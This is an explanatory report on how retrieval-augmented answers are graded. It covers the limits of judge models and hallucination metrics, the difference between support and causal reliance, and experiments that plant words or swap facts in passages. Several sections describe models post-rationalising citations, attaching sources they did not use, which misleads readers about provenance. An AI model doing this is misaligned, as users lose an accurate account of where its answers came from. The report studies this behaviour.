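# Limits of judge models and automated hallucination metrics in grading retrieval-augmented answers

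## How retrieval-augmented answers are produced and graded

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. Without them, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, which ends at some date, contains gaps and errors, and leaves out private company files and recent news. Retraining is expensive, and outsiders usually cannot retrain a commercial model because they have no access to its weights, the numbers that store what it learned. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term RAG in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its weights.

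### From question to answer

Before any questions arrive, developers cut the documents into passages and convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They store the embeddings in an index. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the process of answering a question into retrieval, fusion and generation. In retrieval, the retriever converts the question into an embedding and returns the handful of passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Some retrievers match words instead, which is more reliable for proper names and product codes, and many systems use both methods and merge the results. In fusion, the software joins the passages to the question in the model's input. There are more elaborate ways to feed in the passages, but plain joining is the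 default and works with any model that can take a long enough input. In generation, the model writes the answer.

The supplied evidence, which many papers call the context, is the text that ends up in the model's input. It excludes any passage in the collection that did not reach the model, however relevant.

One public example is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 round, in which the organisers gave participants 105 long questions and a collection of web text. The same collection was used in 2024, and *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains about 113.5 million passages, each ten sentences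 long and overlapping the next by five sentences. One question was about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business interests. Systems had to answer in at most 400 words and cite the passages meant to support their sentences. In a sample answer by the model Qwen3 32B, a sentence on unequal pay for female and college athletes has a citation, but a sentence on racial and gender disparities in leadership has none.

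Citations are optional in RAG. When an answer includes them, the model usually generates them as part of the text, and this process does not guarantee that the cited passage supports the sentence.

Newer systems follow a less rigid order of steps. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The supplied evidence then accumulates over several searches, so anyone checking the answer needs a record of all of them.

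### Why machines do the grading

At TREC 2024, participants could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence of an answer, and each passage was typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. The organisers could not pay people to read them all, so human assessors looked only at the first passage cited for each sentence, as Thakur and colleagues explain. This still required almost 11,000 human judgments across 45 submissions and 36 questions.

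Unsupported details are easier to miss in longer documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a dataset with documents of up to 94,000 characters, so they collected up to six human labels per item.

A model does the same reading for far less money, and several groups have come to depend on its scores. Developers want a new score each time they change the retriever, the model or the wording of the instructions, because any of these changes can alter every answer. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes a scoring tool designed for this purpose and connected to LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building retrieval-augmented systems. Businesses use machine grading too. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) describes a version for multi-turn technical support conversations.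 In 2025, the TREC organisers had the model GPT-OSS 120B grade how well sources supported the answers, alongside NIST's trained assessors. Researchers who lack human labels often train new grading tools on an existing model's verdicts, so one grader's mistakes can pass into the next.

### With and without a reference answer

One way to grade an answer is to compare it with a reference answer, which is prepared in advance and treated as correct. Older scoring programs looked for an exact match or counted shared words, but both methods handle paraphrase poorly, and a language model handles it better. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark for the answer-writing step, GPT-4.1 receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, but not the retrieved passages. It returns 1 if the two answers agree in meaning and 0 if they do not.

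The other option is to compare the answer with the supplied evidence. This works without a reference answer, which people who build a RAG system usually don't have for the questions their users will ask.

Comparing an answer with the reference tests correctness, which is whether the answer is true or matches the reference. Comparing it with the retrieved evidence tests support, which is whether that evidence states or implies what the answer says; papers often call this faithfulness or groundedness. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a customer asks how long the guarantee on a blender lasts. The true answer is three years, but the retriever has fetched an old manual that gives two. An answer of "three years" would be correct but unsupported, and "two years" would be supported but incorrect.

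The word "hallucination" has two senses. Wu and colleagues use it for fluent statements that are factually wrong, while Chen and colleagues use it for statements that the supplied evidence contradicts or does not support. This report uses the second sense because it suits tools that check answers against documents. A statement that the supplied evidence does not support is therefore a hallucination even if it is true, as with the correct answer about the blender.

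### Three families of grader

A prompted judge model is a general-purpose language model instructed in plain language to grade another model's answer. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage, without the question or the rest of the answer, and told it to reply only with full support, partial support or no support. They warned it that fluent text may hide slight inaccuracies and suggested checking whether one could truthfully put "according to the citation" in front of the statement. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists other judges that rate correctness, relevance, coherence or safety, and one that gives marks from 1 to 5. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" alone therefore doesn't specify what the judge compared with what.

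A claim-support score grades an answer claim by claim. In the Ragas faithfulness score, a language model splits the answer into short statements and checks each against the supplied evidence, and the score is the share that pass. This approach is close to using a prompted judge, since a language model makes every check. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a project on language models for financial work, puts the whole procedure into one judge prompt. The judge receives the question, the answer and the retrieved documents, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. If an answer has ten claims, of which eight are supported, one is unsupported and one is ambiguous, its support rate is 0.8 and its hallucination rate is 0.1, because the ambiguous claim counts towards neither. Under the prompt's scoring rules, the support rate of 0.8 then becomes a mark of 4 out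 of 5.

A detector is any automated method that flags hallucinations. Researchers test detectors on datasets that people have already labelled, such as RAGTruth, in which annotators marked hallucinations in model answers. A typical record holds a question, the supplied evidence, an answer and a human label. The researcher runs the detector without showing it the label, then compares its verdict with the label. Some detectors are judge models with a prompt, and others are models trained on labelled examples. SelfCheckGPT instead draws several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a warning sign. Researchers also need a rule for turning detailed labels into a verdict on the whole answer. Chen and colleagues had annotators label each sentence and then gave the whole answer the strictest of those labels, so a single contradicted sentence makes a long answer count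 as hallucinated.

A test of this last kind scores the detector, while a judge's verdict or a claim-support score describes an answer and is only as reliable as the grader that produced it.

| Grader | Question | Evidence | What it grades | Reference answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a reference answer | yes | none | whole answer | yes | match or no match |
| Judge of a single citation | no | one cited passage | one sentence | no | full, partial or no support |
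| Claim-support score | yes | all supplied passages | each claim in the answer | no | share of claims supported |
| Detector on a labelled dataset | usually | usually all supplied passages | usually the whole answer | no | flag or no flag |

All of these graders work from finished text, so none can establish reliance, meaning whether the supplied evidence caused the model's answer or the model would have written the same words from memory.

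### Precision, recall and F1

A detector can miss hallucinations, and it can raise false alarms over answers that are fine. Recall measures the misses and precision the false alarms:

- precision = hallucinated answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged
- recall = hallucinated answers flagged ÷ all hallucinated answers
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 20 of 100 answers contain a hallucination and a detector flags 25 answers, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a detector can't get a good F1 by maximising one and neglecting the other. A detector that flags all 100 answers has perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, which gives it an F1 of only 0.33.

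These figures measure how well the detector finds hallucinated answers. If they measured how well it finds supported answers, its F1 would rise to 0.90 with the same verdicts. Many detectors produce a number rather than a yes or no, so the researcher has to choose the cut-off above which an answer is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more hallucinations and usually raises more false alarms.

Precision, recall and F1 are also used for measurements other than how well a system flags hallucinations. For short answers, F1 often measures the overlap in words between an answer and its reference. At TREC, precision is the share of citations that support their sentences, and recall is the share of sentences that have such support, with half credit for partial support. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported and one without a citation, its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and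 its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Researchers calculate precision and recall by treating one set of labels as the truth. When they compare two graders, such as a judge model and a trained assessor, they often report agreement instead. Percentage agreement is the share of items that both graders labeled the same way. It is easy to understand but can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

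Suppose an assessor finds that 95 of 100 answers are supported and 5 are not. A judge model that outputs "supported" every time agrees with the assessor in 95% of cases but detects none of the unsupported answers.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement one would expect by chance, P<sub>e</sub>:

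κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains how to calculate P<sub>e</sub>: for each label, multiply the share of items the first grader gave that label by the second grader's share, then add the products. The assessor labeled 0.95 of the answers "supported" and 0.05 "unsupported", while the judge labeled them all "supported". So P<sub>e</sub> = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so the numerator of kappa is zero and kappa is 0.

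Another judge might flag six answers, including three of the five bad ones. It misses two bad answers and raises three false alarms, so it also agrees with the assessor on 95 of the 100 answers, with a kappa of about 0.52.

The threshold for an acceptable kappa is a matter of convention. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch called values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. *Assessing relevance*, from a Stanford NLP textbook on search, treats anything below 0.67 as a dubious basis for an evaluation, so a kappa of 0.65 would be substantial by the first standard but dubious by the second. McHugh, who wrote a guide to kappa for health researchers, sets the minimum at 0.60 but also questions the statistic's correction for chance agreement. The correction assumes that graders guess independently, each choosing labels at the same rates as in their overall grades, but trained graders may hardly guess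 at all. She recommends calculating both kappa and percent agreement. Neither figure shows whether the grades are correct, since two graders who make exactly the same mistakes agree on every item and have a kappa of 1.

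## Support and reliance are different properties

Correctness, meaning truth or a match with the reference answer, does not depend on the retrieved documents.

Support is a relation between two texts. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test for it. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". The judge at TREC 2024 used a version of this test. The reader may have to reason a little. In one of the paper's examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The passage supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it never mentions his age. Rashkin and colleagues leave the question of whether the source is right to other checks.

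Reliance is a causal relation. A model relied on a passage for a statement if the passage was among the causes of the model's writing it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. They looked for causes in the training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the causal idea to the supplied evidence, and they measure it by taking passages away. For a single passage, the measure is

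drop = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages but this one)

where p is the probability that the model writes exactly that answer. If removing a passage cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop is log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. A large drop points to reliance. A small one is harder to read, since the model may know the same fact from training and fall back on it once the passage has gone. The drop is therefore a sign of reliance and not its definition.

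Worledge and colleagues point out that whether sources support a sentence does not depend on which model wrote it. Reliance, however, is specific to one model on one occasion.

The blender from the previous section, with its true guarantee of three years, can illustrate every combination of the three properties.

| Correct | Supported | Relied on the manual | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The current manual gives three years. The model reads this and writes "three years". |
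| yes | yes | no | The current manual gives three years. The model writes "three years" from memory. |
| yes | no | yes | An old manual gives a two-year guarantee and three years of spare parts. The model confuses the two lines and writes "three years". |
| yes | no | no | An old manual gives two years. The model ignores it and writes "three years" from memory. |
| no | yes | yes | An old manual gives two years. The model copies it. |
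| no | yes | no | An old manual gives two years. The model learned the same outdated figure in training and writes it from memory. |
| no | no | yes | The current manual gives a three-year guarantee and ten years of spare parts. The model confuses the lines and writes "ten years". |
| no | no | no | The current manual gives three years. The model writes "five years" from a mistaken memory. |

Reliance without support happens when a model misreads a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this case to explain why they look for causes. A search for text that supports "ten years" finds nothing, but a search for what caused the model to write it finds the line about spare parts, which shows a developer what went wrong.

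The top two rows cause more trouble for grading, because the question, the manual and the answer are the same in both.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, combine support and reliance in a definition for citations. A citation pairs a statement with a document, and it is faithful if it meets three conditions:

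- the document is among those that the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document causally affected the statement.

The retrieval condition rules out invented references. Most earlier work on citations tested only whether the source supports the statement, which Wallat and colleagues call citation correctness and treat as necessary but not sufficient. The misread line about spare parts would not meet their definition either, because it led to the statement but didn't support it.

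Their worked example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's night-life. The model answers that the capital is Berlin, and there are three ways it could arrive at a citation:

- It takes the answer from document 1 and cites document 1. This citation is faithful.
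- It already knows the answer, finds that document 1 agrees, and cites document 1. The citation is correct but post-rationalised, meaning that the model attached it to a passage it did not use to produce the statement.
- It already knows the answer, notices the word "Berlin" in document 2, and cites document 2. The citation is post-rationalised and also wrong.

A judge that checks support can catch the citation of the night-life document. It cannot distinguish the other two cases, because both produce the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" with a citation to document 1. Wallat and colleagues conclude that evaluating faithfulness probably requires looking at how the answer was generated as well as at the output.

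A system's design sometimes shows whether an answer relied on the documents it cites. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to attach to it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, however well the documents support the answer. A system that writes citations along with the answer could produce exactly the same text, but its design doesn't show whether the answer relied on those documents.

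They admit that "causally affected" is abstract, so they add two testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on something else. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. A citation that fails either test is suspect, but passing both doesn't prove it faithful.

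### One word, several properties

Readers of this literature have to check what each author means by "faithfulness". Es and colleagues use it to mean support, and the current Ragas documentation page, *Faithfulness*, keeps that meaning. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word the same way in *RT4CHART*, a hallucination detector.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why models produce the outputs they do, use "faithfulness" differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausible if it convinces people. Wallat and colleagues took their term from this tradition, treating a citation as a kind of explanation that the model gives of its own answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) defines faithfulness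 in a third way, as accuracy on all questions the model had enough information to answer, which is closer to correctness.

"Attribution" has the same problem. Rashkin and colleagues mean support by it and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mean causation.

Some metrics have names that suggest reliance but formulas that measure only support. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a toolkit for diagnosing RAG systems, defines "context utilization" by taking the reference answer's claims that also appear in the retrieved passages and computing the share that the model's answer contains. It defines "self-knowledge" as the share of claims in the model's answer that are correct but appear in no retrieved passage. Suppose the reference answer has four claims, the passages contain all four, and a model ignores the passages and writes the same four from memory. Its context utilization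 is 4/4 and its self-knowledge is 0, the same scores as for a model that took everything from the passages. Self-knowledge counts correct claims that the passages lack, but it misses claims the model wrote from memory that the passages also contain.

### Why the texts cannot settle reliance

The Berlin example can be turned into a general argument about judge models:

1. A judge sees only the question, the supplied evidence and the answer.
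2. Reliance is a fact about how the model produced the answer.
3. Two different processes can produce the same answer from the same question and evidence.
4. So no grader limited to those three texts can always tell whether the model relied on the evidence.

The conclusion follows because a grader has to treat identical inputs identically, and answering at random doesn't help. Suppose the grader outputs "relied" with probability p whenever it sees the Berlin texts. When the model did use document 1, the grader is wrong with probability 1 − p, and when the model answered from memory, it is wrong with probability p. The two error rates add up to 1 whatever p is, so lowering one raises the other. A better judge model doesn't change this sum, because its input doesn't show whether the answer came from document 1 or from memory.

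This limit also applies to human graders. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, and that asking them to do so measures plausibility instead. A subject specialist who reads the same three texts as a judge model is no better able to judge reliance than the model is.

**What the judge receives.** The premise is accurate for the graders in the previous section, and some receive even less. In Ragas, the step that checks claims receives the context and the claims but not the question. But an evaluator can also use a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They built their training data so that each answer had only one possible source. When a model already knew a name, they deleted it from the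 passage so that the model had to recall it. They left unknown names in, so the model had to read them. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states of three small open models then separated recalled names from read ones with an F1 of up to 0.96, averaged over the two classes.

Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67 on the same data. That is better than guessing, so the text carries some signal, though Brink and colleagues attribute it to a mild bias in how they built the passages. Their method requires a separate classifier for each model and access to the model's internals, and it works poorly on answers that don't depend on a clear name. Still, it shows that judges are limited by the information they receive, since reliance leaves traces in the model's internals but not reliably in the finished text.

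When a model has read a fact and also remembers it, there may be no sharp answer to whether it relied on the passage. The passage and the memory might both contribute, and Brink and colleagues cite work suggesting that the two signals coexist inside a model. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree for similar reasons. This is a good objection to a yes-or-no label, but it only slightly weakens the argument, because the three texts don't show the degree of reliance either.

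**How often different processes give the same text.** Here the argument is most open to challenge, since it shows only that a grader can't *always* tell. How much the text reveals depends on how likely the same answer would have been without the passage. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of reliance after reading the answer = odds before × p(answer | relied) ÷ p(answer | did not rely)

For Berlin, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is also about 1. The answer therefore gives the grader almost no evidence of whether the model used the source. Suppose the question is instead about a private contract with a penalty of €18,450 a week. A model that reads the contract will nearly always give that figure, while a model that has never seen the contract might guess the figure once in 10,000 attempts. The ratio is then about 10,000, so a grader who began with even odds should be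 almost certain that the model used the contract.

Support is strong evidence of reliance when the model could not have memorized the fact, as with private files, fiction written for a test, or very recent events. Es and colleagues chose Wikipedia pages about events after their model's reported training cutoff for their test set. The answer also has to be hard to guess. If the contract question has a yes-or-no answer, a model without the contract is right about half the time, and the ratio falls to about 2. If two retrieved passages both give the €18,450 penalty, the figure in the answer shows that the model used at least one of them but not which one, so a citation to either could still be unfaithful.

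Copied wording is also evidence of reliance. An answer that repeats a long, unusual sentence from a passage probably came from that passage, because a model writing from memory would have phrased it differently. A repeated mistake, such as a misprint from the manual, is stronger evidence. Wording is weaker evidence when the model may have seen the passage in training. Wikipedia is in the training data of many models, and the models Brink and colleagues tested could recall about half of the names sampled from it.

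When a model could have answered from either the passage or its memory, the classifier in Brink and colleagues' experiments attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. If that figure held everywhere, a grader could assume reliance for every supported answer and usually be right. But, like the judge that approved all 100 answers and got a kappa of 0, it would never detect the exceptions, which here are the answers that came from memory. The figure comes from small models answering short factual questions, so it may not carry over to larger models, which hold far more in memory.

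### Is support enough?

Many people who build or use these systems would say that none of this matters to them, and they have a strong case.

A user who opens the cited document and finds the statement there has good grounds for believing it, as far as the document is trustworthy. How the model came to write the sentence adds nothing to those grounds. People often cite sources for things they already knew. A historian who has known a date since school looks up a source for the footnote, and nobody objects as long as the source gives the date. Rashkin and colleagues had this kind of user in mind when they defined attribution: someone who wants to see whether the underlying sources support a system's statements.

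Organisations whose documents are the authoritative record need only check that an answer agrees with those documents. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The company's policy documents determine the correct answer. Checking against a fixed set of documents also makes every claim auditable, which a check on the model's internal workings would not. Brink and colleagues open their paper with the case of Air Canada, which was liable for its chatbot's false information about refunds on bereavement fares, and use it to argue that users should know where answers come from. But comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's actual policy would have exposed the error whatever had caused it.

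Reliance isn't always good, either. When Brink and colleagues gave models an irrelevant passage along with a question they could answer from memory, relying on the passage raised the risk of error by up to about 70%. Falling back on memory when the answer was in the passage raised it by about 30%. Pushing a model to rely more on its documents would therefore make some answers worse.

This view seems right for a single answer that somebody has checked against a current and trustworthy document. Reliance matters when people use a support score to make predictions about unchecked answers.

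The difference matters partly because documents change. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, mention a documentation passage on `df.append()`, a command that works in version 1 of the data-analysis library pandas. A model may know the command from training, so its answer would agree with the passage even if it didn't use the passage. Version 2 of pandas removed the command. Once the documentation changes, a model that relied on the passage will stop recommending the command, but one that answered from memory may continue to recommend it.

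Suppose a help desk tests 1,000 questions and finds support for every answer, but the model wrote 300 of the answers from memory. The company then changes the rules behind 100 of the questions, including 30 that the model answers from memory. If the model keeps doing so, those 30 answers will be wrong, a risk that the perfect support score did not reveal. Promptly regrading all the answers after the change would catch the errors before customers do, so a company that does this loses little by ignoring reliance. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) measures accuracy on the supplied document separately from the response to a change in the decisive evidence, and compares how training alters each.

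A similar problem arises when documents contradict what the model learned. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models sometimes ignore such documents. The paper is about geographic questions, where most evaluations check only whether an answer is factually correct. These evaluations can't distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right. A support check can catch a model that overrides its documents, but only on questions where the documents disagree with what the model learned. A test that mostly covers well-known facts may include few such questions, so a high score reveals little about how the model will treat a hospital's unusual dosing rule or a company's exception to its normal refund policy.

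People read a citation as showing where a sentence came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance." *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the belief that the cited document influenced the statement as a critical but unverified assumption. Khan and Bhuyan report a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger, but switched its citation to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon after they pasted four words of its answer into that summary.

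The historian's footnote is harmless because readers take it as a place to check the date. Readers often rely on a RAG system's citations for more than that, because many will not open the document or could not easily judge it. Wallat and colleagues consider legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and checking a claim takes expertise. A reader without that expertise may take the citation as a sign that the system worked from the document. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar risk in a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

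Post-rationalised citations can also hide disagreement among the sources. Suppose a model learned in training that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the retriever returns one passage that agrees and four that report newer warnings. If the model answers from memory and then looks for a matching passage, it will cite the one that agrees. A judge that receives only the answer sentence and the cited passage, like the one at TREC 2024, would mark the citation as fully supported.

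## Experiments that test whether an answer relied on the evidence

Experimenters can change a passage, run the model again and compare the two answers. This tells them more about whether the model relied on the passage than the finished text alone does. Researchers have planted words in passages, replaced facts in them and removed whole passages. Others examine the model's internal activity as it writes.

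### Planting words and watching the citation

Wallat and colleagues introduced the planting experiment in 2024 to test citations. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received five passages with each. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin" for a question about the largest penguin, pasted it onto the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase is no evidence for the answer, so if the model now cites the altered passage for it, the model is probably choosing citations by matching words.

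Command R+ cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues describe this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, which goes further than their experiment supports. The 57% is the share of baited passages that the model cited, and the experiment didn't measure how many citations in ordinary, unedited answers are post-rationalised. They also counted only the reruns in which the old phrase came back, so the 12% is 116 of 936 cases, from an initial 1,344. They had no control run to show how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted phrase.

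Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 and added that control. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model earns a reward when its final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan took about 500 questions from each of four datasets, supplied five passages per question and required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. From a cited sentence they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters into another passage. In the new answer they looked for the sentence closest to the old one and checked whether it cited the doctored passage. Their measure is

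attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

The main test inserts the four words into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The second term is zero by design in this test, because deleting the words restores the original input exactly. The model always chose its most probable next word, so it would write its original answer again. The raw rate is therefore already the effect of planting the words.

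| Attributable rate, % | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan report that roughly one in seven of the base model's citations on Wikipedia-based questions was unfaithful, but their counts for the three Wikipedia datasets add up to 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which has web text and longer answers, and they can't tell which of these differences explains it. The gap between 57% and 14% on Natural Questions has no single explanation either, since the two experiments used different models, planted phrases and counting rules.

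The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 2 in its first sentence and passage 4 in its second. The experimenter plants words from the first sentence in passage 4 and checks whether the new answer cites passage 4 anywhere. It usually will, because the second sentence still needs that source. Without planting, the citation rate was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected these passages for being cited. With planting, it fell to between 79% and 90%, a drop of 10.4 to 21.1 percentage points. Without the control, those raw rates would suggest widespread post-rationalisation.

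A citation rate that starts at 100% can only fall, and some citations will disappear whenever the model rewrites its answer, so these negative numbers don't mean that planting discourages citation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effects became positive, at 10.6 to 19.7 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The control made little difference when they swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, because without planted words the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

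Reinforcement learning did not make citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch were statistically indistinguishable from the base model, and R-Search was worse by 3.0 points on RAGTruth, the only significant difference. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. The agents had also been trained to search, but here they had to work from fixed passages. Still, one would expect this result when the reward doesn't depend on the citations.

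In the Heath Ledger example from the previous section, the article supporting the answer was still in the input when the citation moved, so the citation depended on the wording and did not reliably track the source of the statement. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing the doctored passage might instead count as following instructions, since the passage does contain some of the claim's words and the prompt told the model to use only the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits. It would fit best where the four planted words happen to state the whole fact.

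A moved citation does not prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the article both times and then picked a citation by matching words. An unmoved citation is even weaker evidence that the answer came from the cited passage, since a model could answer from memory, search the passages carefully for the best support and cite the right one every time. Planting therefore detects post-rationalisation only when the model chooses its citations carelessly.

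### Substituting a false fact

To test whether an answer relied on the passage, experimenters replace the key fact in the passage with a false one. If the passage gives Bonn as the capital of Germany, a model that answers "Bonn" must have used it, while "Berlin" suggests the model answered from memory. Ordinary answers are hard to interpret because the passage and the model's memory agree, so the answer could have come from either.

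In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) automated the substitution on a large scale, using questions and passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program finds the named person, place, date or other entity that answers the question and replaces every occurrence of it in the passage with another entity of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953. In one altered passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears in 1858 to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous. Each of the 99,094 records keeps both answers, so an evaluator can count how often a model gives the new one and how often the old. Ju and colleagues did not test any models on the dataset, and it leaves out most questions whose answer isn't a named entity, such as yes-or-no questions and those that ask for a description.

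*FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used a similar dataset, NQ-Swap, which alters names and numbers in passages for Natural Questions. With ordinary retrieval, four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the altered answer in 67% to 75% of cases. On altered TriviaQA passages, the range was 58% to 76%. The remaining answers did not necessarily all come from memory, because the scoring required an exact match and would reject the altered answer if it was worded differently.

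In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed whole documents. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing its names, dates and numbers. Hand-written rules kept each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties and events stayed in order. Each question requires the same reasoning in the real and fictitious versions, but the model can't have memorised the fictitious facts.

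All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and the largest drop for a single type of question was 15.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% over the whole benchmark. Familiar subjects therefore made the questions easier even though the documents contained the information needed. Some of the effect could come from the invented names being harder to process, rather than from the models having no remembered facts to use.

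Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models were reciting the real answers, and found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the fact from the original document. They conclude that memory mostly affects how well a model reasons about a document, and that outright recall is rare. But the questions also use the invented names, and a question about a made-up space programme gives a model little reason to recall Apollo. The low rate may therefore not apply to a passage that keeps the real name and changes a single fact. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the entities, accuracy fell until about half were new and then partly recovered, which suggests that mixing familiar names with changed facts is itself a source of errors.

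A model may also have good reason to distrust an altered passage. In one Faithfulness-QA record, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the same passage mentions the Amritsar White Sox. A careful human reader would suspect a mistake. If a model answers "Chicago", the test counts this as a failure to follow the passage, although the model may have read it closely enough to notice the error. Ju and colleagues acknowledge these implausible edits. All 200 records they checked automatically passed, but the check did not cover plausibility.

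Real retrieved passages can be wrong too. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had each model answer once from memory and once with a passage, and checked both answers against the truth. On their TriviaQA questions, which came from a dataset built to contain conflicts, Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate with the passages (57.1%) than from memory (80.8%). Yu and colleagues warn that their method for making models follow passages will also make them follow wrong ones.

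Whether "Berlin" counts as a failure therefore depends partly on the instructions. If the model is told to report what the documents state, it should answer "Bonn", perhaps with a warning. If it is only asked for the capital of Germany, "Berlin" is the better answer, but that answer is weak evidence of how the model treats passages it has no reason to doubt.

### Removing the evidence

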